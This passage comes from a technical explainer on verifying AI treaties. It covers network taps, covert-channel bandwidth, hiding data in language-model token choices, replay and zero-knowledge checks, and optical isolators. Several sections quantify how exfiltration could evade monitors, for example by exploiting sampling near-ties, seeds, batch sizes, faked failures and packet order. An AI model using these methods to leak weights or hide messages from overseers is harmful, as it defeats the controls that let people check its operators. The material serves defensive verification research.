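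For arbitrary tokens, V is 200,000 and the limit is 3.9. In ordinary text, the preceding words rule out most candidates for the next token. If 1,000 plausible candidates remain for each token, the limit rises to 6.9. The last row of the table extends the calculation to very predictable text, such as a standard refusal.

| Candidates per token | Tokens guessed in a month with one chip | With 1,000 chips |
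|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 23.7 |

Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or calculating one hash over about 100 packets. Ten tokens seem too few for predictable text, because the attacker can use a language model to try the most likely sentences first. A hash over 100 tokens is much safer, since even ten candidates for each token would give 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The attack is probably slower than the table suggests, because Bitcoin chips cannot hash such messages, and a custom chip might be 10 to 100 times slower.

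Longer groups do not help if the verifier already has a copy of the whole text. The verifier can hash a leaked document and check whether that document left the building, if it can guess where each group begins and ends.

Today's messages often contain details the verifier may not know, such as an identification code, and these would block the attack. But future formats may leave them out, and the prover can also hide data in a code that nobody can predict. Cankaya and colleagues want separate rules to limit such unpredictable content, including precise times and chip temperatures.

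A secret 128-bit random number in each hash would give better protection, since even a one-word answer would then have 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. The design does not include such a number, and each obvious way of choosing it causes trouble:

- If the verifier chooses the number, it can include it in its guesses, and the protection disappears.
- If the verifier's hash processor chooses it in secret, the processor can try about 256 numbers until the first 8 bits of the hash match a byte of stolen data. The prover would recalculate the hash and find it correct.
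- If the prover's machines choose it, they can use the same trick to send out forbidden results, because the prover receives a copy of every hash.

A modified coin flip could avoid all three problems. The prover would commit to a secret number before the traffic arrived, the verifier would send in its own number, and the hash processor would use the XOR of the two. The prover would disclose its number only to the hash processor, whose output it watches. The verifier outside could not work out the result, and neither side could control it. The prover would have to store its numbers with the data so that the auditing environment could check them after a challenge.

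### What can still get out

The largest remaining channel is data hidden in the model's answers, which the warden passes on unchanged. Cankaya and colleagues also estimate how much the prover could send by varying the traffic itself or by faking failures.

Suppose the warden releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Each 10-millisecond window can hold up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. If the prover can choose how many to send, it can convey up to log₂(625,000), or about 19, bits per window. At 100 windows a second, that is about 1,900 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.13 seconds.

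The order of the packets can carry far more. Studies of covert channels usually consider a single connection, but here the prover controls all of them and can choose which one sends the next packet. If 1,000 equally busy connections share the link, each choice conveys up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. At 62.5 million packets a second, the order could carry about 620 million bits a second, enough to leak a terabyte of model weights in under four hours.

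Cankaya and colleagues would close both channels by giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window and sending the connections in an order set by the warden. Connections with no data to send would need dummy packets. The prover could still signal by opening and closing connections. If a server can end a connection in any of the 6,000 windows in a minute, the choice of window can convey up to 12.6 bits, so the parties would need rules for this too.

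Failures are harder to regulate because some are real. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or roughly one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. By faking a failure during an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the prover can encode up to log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits, in the point where the answer breaks off. Faking 96 failures a day would leak about 1,200 bits, enough for an encryption key every five hours.

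This calculation counts only the information conveyed by where an answer stops, but the prover can also choose which answers to interrupt. A data centre of this size could produce about 4.3 billion such answers a day, and choosing 96 of them conveys about 2,600 more bits. This raises the total limit to nearly 4,000 bits a day, if an accomplice can see all the answers.

As countermeasures, Cankaya and colleagues propose looking for suspicious failure rates and having the warden interrupt some answers at random. Even 9,600 random interruptions a day, a hundred times the number of real failures, would affect only one answer in 450,000. An accomplice who watched a million of its own answers would therefore see about two of these interruptions, which would hardly disturb a message made up of 96 failures. Checking each customer's failure rate would work better, because 96 failures in a million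 answers is thousands of times the normal rate.

Cankaya estimates that a total of very roughly 100 bits a second could still get past a well-restricted north-south tap. He calls such figures informed guesses because he had no data on the traffic that real AI data centres exchange with the outside, and he considers that traffic the most important unknown. At 100 bits a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years. But an efficient code needs only 16 to 32 bits per token, so the same channel could carry 270,000 to 540,000 tokens of text a day, the length of several novels.

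The SeGaDev is therefore much better at stopping the theft of a model than at stopping a short report on a secret experiment. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and want additional checks on what the chips inside are doing. Taps on east-west links could provide some of these checks, but they would have to handle much heavier traffic.

### Cost and storage

The hardware for the north-south taps would be cheap compared with the data centre. Cankaya starts from a group of 256 Nvidia chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including the standard text around it, the group sends out 0.77 gigabits a second. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. To be safe, he assumes a hundred times as much and arrives at this list:

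| Component | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable chips (FPGAs) | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Optical transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| All parts | | | $885,000 |

An FPGA is a chip that engineers configure after it is made, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to plant a back door for a particular use. xAI's Colossus 1, a comparable data centre, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01% to the cost. If each side added its own processors to check every packet, the added cost would still be below 0.03%. The estimate excludes guards, cameras and everything else needed to stop the prover from running a cable around the taps.

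Reliability may matter more to the operator than the price of the parts. A tap that fails can cut off all the chips behind it, and Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips can earn $100,000 a day. Taps on the east-west links would cost up to about 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, depending on where they go.

Storage costs more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that together produce 200 million tokens a second, with one message and one hash for each token. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of hashes, and the prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of messages. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the prover's drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centre. This figure covers only one copy and leaves out the computers to run the drives, but it also assumes no compression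 and a very wasteful message format.

Calculating one hash per 100 messages would cut the verifier's share to 2 petabytes and prevent most dictionary attacks, but it would complicate the verifier's challenges. Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token packets, and a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to produce both answers and record where the boundary falls. A single hash for a whole month would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. Cankaya lists the group size as an open question.

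### What engineers have built so far

The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They point out that the parts already exist. Splitters are sold commercially, stock exchanges use FPGA taps at these speeds, and NetWarden rewrote headers at 100 gigabits a second. They expect a small demonstration to need one AI server, one FPGA-based SeGaDev and one server for checking. They estimate that it would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

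The combination is untested. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an active warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA, and that the system of mutual checks still needs engineering tests and attacks by specialists. NetWarden's results are weak evidence of how well the approach would work between two hostile governments, because the switch's owner trusted it.

The closest hardware project is at Amodo Design, an engineering company in Sheffield. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the company is building a pilot that combines network taps with the re-running of model outputs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on packet hashing and tap design. This work would test how the SeGaDev collects evidence, but not necessarily its header rewriting, coin flips or re-timing. Amodo's engineers also advised Cankaya on his study of taps, so the pilot is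 not an entirely independent check.

Amodo also built a simpler prototype that limits the amount of data exchanged between trays of AI chips, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Such a limit is meant to prevent large training runs while still letting the chips answer customers, and it does not require recording the traffic.

*Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, offers a software testbed for a packet-hashing tap and reports that Amodo rated only four of the necessary lines of engineering work as active. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on verifying AI agreements, and that all such research has cost less than £15 million. Milton is open about his interest in more funding. He asks the UK's AI Security Institute to review the Sheffield pilot and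 to try to disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

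## Checking model outputs by running them again

The Secure Gateway Device cleans up headers and timing but passes a model's answers on unchanged. Those answers can carry a hidden message, because a language model usually has several acceptable next words. Suppose a chatbot has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" a probability of 40%, "warm" 30%, "cloudy" 20% and "wet" 10%. A sender who uses secret data to choose the next word can hide about 1.85 bits in that choice on average and still use each word as often as the model normally would.

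In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cite a 2002 proof that a sender can hide data in text so well that no practical test of the text alone will reliably find it, if basic cryptography is secure. They propose running the request again to see whether the declared model would have chosen the same words.

### Seeds and replay

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step, called sampling, picks one. In one common method, the program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the candidates in proportion to their probabilities, so that "sunny" covers 0 to 0.4, "warm" 0.4 to 0.7, "cloudy" 0.7 to 0.9 and "wet" 0.9 to 1. It then draws a random number in that range. If it draws 0.62, the next token is "warm".

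Computers calculate such numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Anyone who knows the seed and the probabilities can work out that the next word should have been "warm". Many programs instead use the Gumbel-Max method, which adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can predict this result too.

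A replay check has four steps:

1. A trusted log records the request, the answer, the seed and the sampling settings.
2. The checking computer feeds the request and the finished answer into its own copy of the declared model, which calculates the probabilities at every position in a single pass.
3. The computer uses the seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the logged answer and examines any mismatches.

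The checking computer reads the logged answer instead of writing its own, because one different word would change all the predictions after it. Reading is also typically three to five times faster than writing an answer token by token. In Cankaya's scheme, these checks run in the isolated auditing environment inside the facility.

### Why honest runs differ

Even if the facility reports an output honestly, the rerun may not match it, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, since it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

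Such differences rarely change the chosen word. If the random number is 0.62, a tiny shift in the probabilities still gives "warm", but if it is 0.69999, the same shift can change the word to "cloudy". Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the resulting tree of answers, every answer continued with the same token. For a smaller model run on the researchers' own equipment, the figure was 99.8%.

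A dishonest sender can hide data in these near-ties and blame rounding for the mismatches.

### How much can still hide

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room the near-ties leave. They ran four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, their method estimates how likely rounding noise is to have produced it under the recorded seed, and sorts it into one of three classes:

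- **Safe:** noise could plausibly explain the token. If k tokens are plausible at that position, the sender can hide at most log₂(k) bits. Usually only one is plausible, which leaves 0 bits.
- **Suspicious:** noise is an unlikely explanation, but the token is among the model's top candidates. With a cut-off at the top eight, the sender can hide at most 3 bits.
- **Dangerous:** noise is an unlikely explanation and the token is not among the top candidates. It could carry about 16 bits, the maximum for any token.

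On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, the average limit was below 0.5% of the maximum, or 0.08 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of results. At 400 million tokens a second, the first rate would flag up to 4 million honest tokens every second and the second would flag 40,000, so at either rate a single flag does not prove that the token was dishonest.

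They calculate that their method would slow the theft of a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200 days, if the servers send out a terabyte a day. A large data centre can send far more. Cankaya assumes that a Hopper chip, an Nvidia model from 2022, generates 2,000 tokens a second. For 200,000 such chips, the limit is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

This rate is 400,000 times the 100 bits a second that Cankaya estimated could still get past a well-restricted tap on the data centre's outside links. At this rate, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would leave in 2.3 days, or 2.9 days with the unrounded 0.08 bits.

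To reach this rate, an attacker would have to control every chip, use the full allowance at every token and avoid any response to the flags. Its accomplice would have to see every answer, know the seeds and predict the model's probabilities. An accomplice who sees only 1% of the answers would need about 230 days. However, the 0.5% figure comes from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by looking for prompts that produce more near-ties.

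### Telling a message from noise

A single mismatch could be an accident, but thousands form a pattern. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the evidence and had not proposed this rule. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the alarm sounded for every honest series of 250 answers and for none of the dishonest ones. The attacker had used only near-ties among the top candidates, whereas honest noise occasionally produced a lower-ranked token.

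Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer has mismatches that noise seldom causes and falls otherwise, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 200. If an honest server's traffic resembles the traffic used to set up the test, its score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts.

This method caught the attacker who didn't know the seeds after a median of 6 to 14 answers. But a prover who runs its own servers may well know the seeds, and can then limit its changes to the closest ties. The table shows the results for an attacker who knows the seeds, at the highest leak rate tested on each model. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

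| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

Both mixture-of-experts models were noisier, which made the attack harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute this to the architecture. If the undetected rate of 0.03 bits per token held across the 200,000 chips, an attacker could still send out a terabyte in under eight days. A real monitor could examine far more than 250 answers, but this helps only if the attack causes more of the mismatches the monitor looks for than noise does in honest runs.

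Replay can also reveal whether the prover ran a different model from the one it declared. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measures how far the logged token's score falls short of the expected token's score. In the paper's tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy that stored each parameter in 4 bits.

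They also let the provider and the checker use different Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were still enough to detect all four deviations tested. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mismatch between the chips made a small change in the sampling settings hard to detect. This work does not independently confirm the results of Rinberg and colleagues, because the two teams shared several members.

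### Reproducing the rounding

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* takes a stricter approach. Cankaya found that rounding is almost always repeatable if the checker knows the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes constantly during use, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

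He tested unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models. On each of seven Nvidia products, ten runs of the same model gave identical results down to the last bit. The H100's results also matched the H200's, but not the A100's. The exceptions were a few routines for models stored as low-precision integers, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in an order that changes from run to run.

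A verifier may not want to rely on the prover's type of chip, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. For one of the two main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it exactly reproduced the results of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the A100, it also reproduced the other block, with 71 million intermediate values, and a run of the whole model. For an H100 processing a text of only 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one step differed because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program did not imitate. The program does not yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

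According to MIRI, the paper won a Best Paper award at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. It independently reproduced the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor with no loss of precision. These multiplications make up most of the work in running a language model.

With exact replay, only one token is correct at each position, so the sender can no longer use rounding as an excuse. But a dishonest prover still has three ways to influence the answer:

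- **The seed.** A prover who chooses the seeds can keep trying new ones until an answer fits its message, as with the random numbers in hashes, and replay will confirm that answer. The seeds could instead come from a coin flip like the one in the Secure Gateway Device.
- **The batch size.** The prover can try several batch sizes and keep the one whose rounding tips a near-tie the right way. Fixed batch sizes would prevent this, as would software whose results do not depend on batch size. An early version of such software ran about 20% slower, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports little slowdown with its V4 model.
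- **The model.** If the prover has trained the declared model to hide messages, replay will reproduce them faithfully.

The rounding can also expose undeclared work. If a prover runs eight requests in a batch but reports only seven, the results may not match a replay with seven. However, the effect of batch size disappeared when the chips read texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. In Cankaya's tests, the results depended on the number of other requests in the batch, not their content. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports an exception for models that convert text into lists of numbers for search. In one low-precision format, the results depended on what other texts were in the batch, so a checker would need a record of the whole batch.

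### Can a whole data centre be repeatable?

A commenter on Cankaya's system overview objected that exact replay is much more burdensome than the draft implies. Every part of the software, including vendors' closed code, has to be repeatable at once, and any update can break that repeatability. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep testing it forever. Both honest and forbidden work would slow down, so serious developers would have a reason to move to unmonitored chips.

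Cankaya replied that popular programs for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. He added that developers want repeatability anyway because it makes training more stable, and that the information a checker needs reveals very little about a company's technology. The commenter then conceded the point for running models but not for training them.

Cankaya's measurements support this concession, although he tested rented chips and not a working data centre that updates its software every few weeks. He did not test training, where some standard routines still add numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. To check a randomly chosen step, the verifier's computers would need the model's complete state just before that step, which can take up terabytes. Cankaya suggests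 checking the use of models first, and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

### How many answers to check

The verifier does not have to replay everything. Suppose a fraction p of all records is false and the verifier picks records at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being honest. The probability that n picks are all honest is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the verifier finds at least one false record with probability

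1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 randomly chosen records has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than the number checked. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false.

| Checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
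|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day from a large model would take about three server processors, before counting the extra work of imitating the rounding. That extra work would multiply the number of processors by at least ten, which is still tiny for a data centre with 200,000 AI chips.

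The formula assumes that one false record is enough to prove cheating. Exact replay nearly meets this assumption, but statistical replay does not, because a single answer with a few hidden bits looks like noise. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are false, the verifier needs 460 checks to find one of them with 99% confidence, but 12,460 to find a hundred.

Like the Secure Gateway Device, random checks stop bulk theft better than small leaks. Cankaya's example of a data centre with 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so falsifying 0.1% of the records would produce 17 million false ones daily. A prover that falsifies only 10,000 a day has a 99.8% chance of passing 3,000 daily checks, and about an even chance of passing them for a whole year. At 2,000 tokens per answer and 16 bits per token, those 10,000 records could carry up to 40 megabytes a day, a rate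 at which leaking a terabyte would take 68 years.

### Proofs instead of replay

Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired some of the warhead comparisons, could make replay unnecessary. The prover would show mathematically that the declared model gives the recorded answer, and the verifier's computers would not need to handle any readable data.

Producing such proofs is slow. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. An ordinary pass over 2,048 tokens should take that chip well under a second, so the proof takes over a thousand times as long. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

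They cite an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya assumes one proof for the whole answer, which would take about 13 minutes. His figure is the relevant one for checking a finished answer, because the model can process the full text in one pass.

At this speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 3,000 daily proofs would occupy 28 of the 200,000 chips. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as many chips, based on how zkLLM's compute needs grew with smaller models. If compute needs instead grew in proportion to model size, the proofs would occupy 2,800 chips, or 1.4% of the data centre. Random sampling could therefore make proofs practical long before anyone can prove every answer.

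| Method | Who handles readable data | Room left for hidden data in the choice of tokens | Work compared with one normal pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical replay | Isolated checking computers | About 0.1 bits per token in the best-known test | About the same |
| Exact replay in software | Isolated checking computers | None, if seeds and batch sizes are fixed and the model is honest | At least 10 times |
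| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the prover | Depends on how closely the proof follows the chip's rounding | Over 1,000 times with zkLLM |

Current zero-knowledge proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so their results can differ slightly from those of an AI chip. This brings back the near-ties that exact replay removes. Imitating the chip's rounding inside a proof would fix this, but Cankaya considers that an open research question and does not know how much overhead it would add. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest models, and want to use them to verify training.

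## The path of a challenge and a verdict in MIRI's 2026 design

To replay an answer, a computer has to read the prover's data in plain form, and the verifier will accept the result only if it trusts that computer. In a working paper for MIRI dated 23 June 2026, Cankaya proposes placing several rival computers in an isolated part of the prover's building and describes the links that connect them to the outside. Nobody has built this auditing environment yet, but its links use ordinary optical parts, so data sheets and laboratory measurements give a fair idea of how well they would work.

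### One audit from start to finish

When an audit begins, the verifier has a long list of hashes and the prover has the data behind them. A hash doesn't show whether it covers a chatbot's answer, a file transfer or pieces of both. The prover therefore keeps a manifest, which lists what each range of hashes contains. It can give the verifier a version with general labels, such as "file download", and keep the details private. The verifier doesn't have to believe the labels, because the audit checks them. In Cankaya's draft, an audit runs as follows:

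1. The verifier picks a hash at random and sends it into the auditing environment over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash, the manifest entry and the details needed for replay.
3. Optical splitters deliver the same input to at least three separate sets of computers. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. Each set checks the data against the hash and the manifest, and reassembles the packets into readable files.
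5. Each set replays the computation and screens it for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.
6. The sets compare their verdicts.
7. If they all agree, the verdict leaves over a sanitized link, and both parties get a copy.

If all is well, the verdict need only repeat the challenged hash. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An audit can also end early. A prover that cannot produce data matching the hash fails outright. If the replay gives a different result, the prover may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties have to investigate. If the outputs of the sets of computers differ, no verdict leaves and the mismatch prompts an investigation.

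The verifier can challenge old records for as long as the hashes and data remain in storage. It could run next year's screening software on this year's records, so a cheat would have to evade software that doesn't exist yet. Cankaya adds that these audits deter nobody if the penalty comes too late to matter.

### Controlled ingress

The challenge link needs very little capacity. Three thousand 32-byte hashes a day come to 96 kilobytes, or about 9 bits a second. New screening software would be larger, but it could be sent slowly. A plain laser and detector would be enough. Fast transceivers contain signal-processing chips that are hard for even one side to trust, and this link could do without them.

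The prover's main worry is light travelling the wrong way. The verifier's own computers sit at the inner end of this fibre, with access to readable customer data and model weights. A signal sent back along the fibre would reach the verifier without passing any check. Cankaya combines four measures against this:

- The verifier's end has a laser but no light detector.
- An optical isolator lets light travel inwards and blocks most of the light travelling outwards.
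- The receiving end has a light detector but no laser.
- Splitters before and after the isolator let the prover watch the link, including the blocked direction.

A manufacturer makes the simplest kind of splitter by heating two fibres and stretching them until their glass cores fuse. Light in one core gradually crosses into the other, and the length of the fused part determines how much crosses. The splitter needs no power and contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Cankaya also wants the optical parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can demand one at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory.

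Each splitter reduces the light that continues down the link. Suppose a 1-milliwatt laser sends a challenge through two splitters that each give half the light to the prover, an isolator that absorbs 13%, and a three-way splitter for the checking computers. Each set of computers receives about 0.07 milliwatts, which is ample for such a slow signal.

A splitter also carries light in reverse. This lets the prover watch the blocked direction, but it could also let someone send light into the link through a monitoring fibre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore combine splitters with isolators in the Secure Gateway Device, so that a party can observe the other side's signal without interfering with it.

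None of these parts can stop the verifier from sending secret orders to its own computers inside the building. If the verifier can challenge any of the day's 17 billion requests, each choice can convey about 34 bits. An order might specify which part of the model weights to steal first. The parties could pick the challenges with a coin-flip protocol, but then the verifier couldn't single out suspicious records. The prover is safer if it assumes that such orders get through and concentrates on what leaves the building.

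### How much light an isolator lets back

A common type of isolator has a magnetic element between two polarisers, each of which passes only light vibrating in one direction. Incoming light passes the first polariser, and the magnetic element rotates its vibration by 45 degrees to match the second. The element rotates returning light by another 45 degrees in the same direction, so the light reaches the first polariser vibrating at a right angle to the direction it passes, and the polariser blocks it.

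This works perfectly only if the turn is exactly 45 degrees. If the angle is off by δ, the isolator lets back a fraction of the light equal to

sin²(δ).

An error of 0.6 degrees lets about one part in 10,000 of the light back through, and an error of 4.6 degrees lets through more than one part in 200. The angle changes with temperature and with the wavelength of the light, which changes the isolation.

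Engineers measure isolation in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides the returning light by ten, so an isolator rated at 40 dB lets one ten-thousandth of it back through. According to RP Photonics' *Faraday Isolators*, reaching about 60 dB can require a dual-stage isolator, essentially two isolators in a row. The table compares products from three makers, described in Laser Components' *2 in 1 Polarization Insensitive Isolator* (2023), Tatsuta's *1550nm PM Isolator for LiDAR* (2025) and MKS's *Fiber Optic In-Line Isolators*. Return loss describes how little light the isolator itself reflects. At 55 dB, it reflects about three millionths of the light that reaches it.

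| Isolator | Peak isolation | Minimum at 23 °C | Minimum from 0 to 70 °C | Return loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Components, single stage | Not stated | 32 dB | 22 dB | 55 dB |
| Laser Components, dual stage | Not stated | 46 dB | 40 dB | 55 dB |
| Tatsuta, single stage | 42 dB | 28 dB | Not stated | 50 dB |
| Tatsuta, dual stage | 58 dB | 45 dB | Not stated | 50 dB |
| MKS, dual stage | Over 52 dB | Not stated | Not stated | 55–60 dB |

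Tatsuta's guaranteed figures are 13 or 14 dB below its typical peaks, so 20 or more times as much light may get through. A treaty would have to rely on the guaranteed figures.

Suppose someone hides a 1-milliwatt laser in the receiving equipment and shines it backwards through an isolator rated at 40 dB. A tenth of a microwatt still comes out, which at the common wavelength of 1,550 nanometres is about 780 billion photons (particles of light) a second. If a sensitive receiver needed 1,000 photons for each bit, the hidden laser could send it 780 million bits a second. The next table, which ignores noise and other losses, shows what happens if the prover adds more isolators of the same kind.

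| Isolators in a row | Light that gets through | Bits per second, at most | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 microwatts | 780 million | 0.3 microseconds |
| 2 | 10 picowatts | 78,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| 3 | 1 femtowatt | 7.8 | 33 seconds |
| 4 | 0.0001 femtowatts | 0.0008 | 4 days |

Three or four isolators would make the theft of model weights hopeless, but they would not stop the leak completely. Removing the laser eliminates the source of the light. It is also easier to verify, because an inspector can check that the laser is missing, whereas an isolator has to work well enough at every wavelength an attacker might use.

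Researchers who study quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys using very faint light, have tested isolators against such attackers. *Quantum key distribution component loopholes in 1500-2100 nm range* (2022) reports that all three isolators tested let more light back as the wavelength increased beyond the range they were built for. Makers usually state the isolation only for standard telecom wavelengths, so someone with a laser at another wavelength could get far more light through than the stated figures suggest. *Spectral side channels of wavelength-division multiplexer in quantum key distribution* (2025) describes measurements of isolators and other parts using a laser that covers a broad range of wavelengths. The parties to a treaty could test randomly chosen samples the same way.

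Strong light can also weaken an isolator. In *Protecting fiber-optic quantum key distribution sources against light-injection attacks* (2022), researchers shone a high-power laser backwards into several isolators, and the isolation fell to as little as 17.2 dB, which lets about 2% of the light through. They recommend adding an outer isolator to absorb the attack and not counting it towards the protection. An attack on the challenge link would require a strong laser inside the auditing environment, but the verifier could attack the verdict link from outside because its isolator faces the other way. Magnets are also a concern, and Thorlabs advises keeping steel and magnetic objects at least 5 centimetres from its isolators.

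Even without a laser at the receiving end, the verifier can supply the light. QKD researchers call this a Trojan-horse attack: the attacker sends a bright pulse into a device and analyses the reflection. A rigged receiver could send data back by varying how much light it reflects. If it reflected up to 1% of a 1-milliwatt beam, a 40 dB isolator would still let 1 nanowatt back, enough for 7.8 million bits a second under the same assumptions. So the isolator is still needed after the laser is removed. The isolator's own reflections are less of a danger. *Risk analysis of Trojan-horse attacks on practical quantum key distribution systems* (2014) measured them and found nothing that would have helped an attacker.

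Reflections complicate the prover's monitoring. Cankaya writes that there should never be a signal in the blocked direction, but a 1-milliwatt challenge produces an echo of about 3 nanowatts at an isolator with a return loss of 55 dB. That is 300 times brighter than a signal leaking through two isolators. The prover would have to distinguish the echo from a message, or detect each challenge and retransmit it with its own laser. Retransmitting would break the light path completely, but the verifier would then want proof that the prover had not changed the challenge.

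### Why the computers come in threes

The auditing environment could be as small as three server racks, with its own guards and no other connection to the data centre. It needs stricter protection than the AI chips outside it. The verifier can tolerate a small leak from those chips, because a prover that smuggles out a few bits a second still can't do much with its forbidden work. In the auditing environment, the verifier's own programmable computers handle the prover's model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a single-digit number of bits could matter.

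He prefers one such environment in every monitored facility, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But every additional site is another place where secrets could leak. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its data there.

Each party supplies computers it trusts, from different supply chains and with different software. A back door in one set should make its results differ from the others'. This protection fails if the sets share a weakness, for instance because all three use the same open-source program to unpack files. An earlier research system, SAFER PATH, was meant for physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip. The comparison also depends on the exact replay described earlier, because the three sets have to produce identical results.

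Two sets would be enough to reveal a disagreement. A third can help show which set is wrong, if the third party is neutral. The third set cannot outvote the others, because nothing leaves unless all three agree. Each party can therefore block any verdict, but doing so starts an investigation.

*Double Blind Evals*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI systems when both sides have secrets, instead uses a single shared machine with an enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it runs. Each participant checks that hash before releasing any data. This is far simpler than three racks of rival computers, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. That may be acceptable for an AI company and its auditor, but Cankaya doubts that a government would trust a foreign manufacturer to resist pressure from its own state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level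 Governance of AI Compute*, observes that engineers have barely examined most of the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on.

### Simple checkers and fast machines

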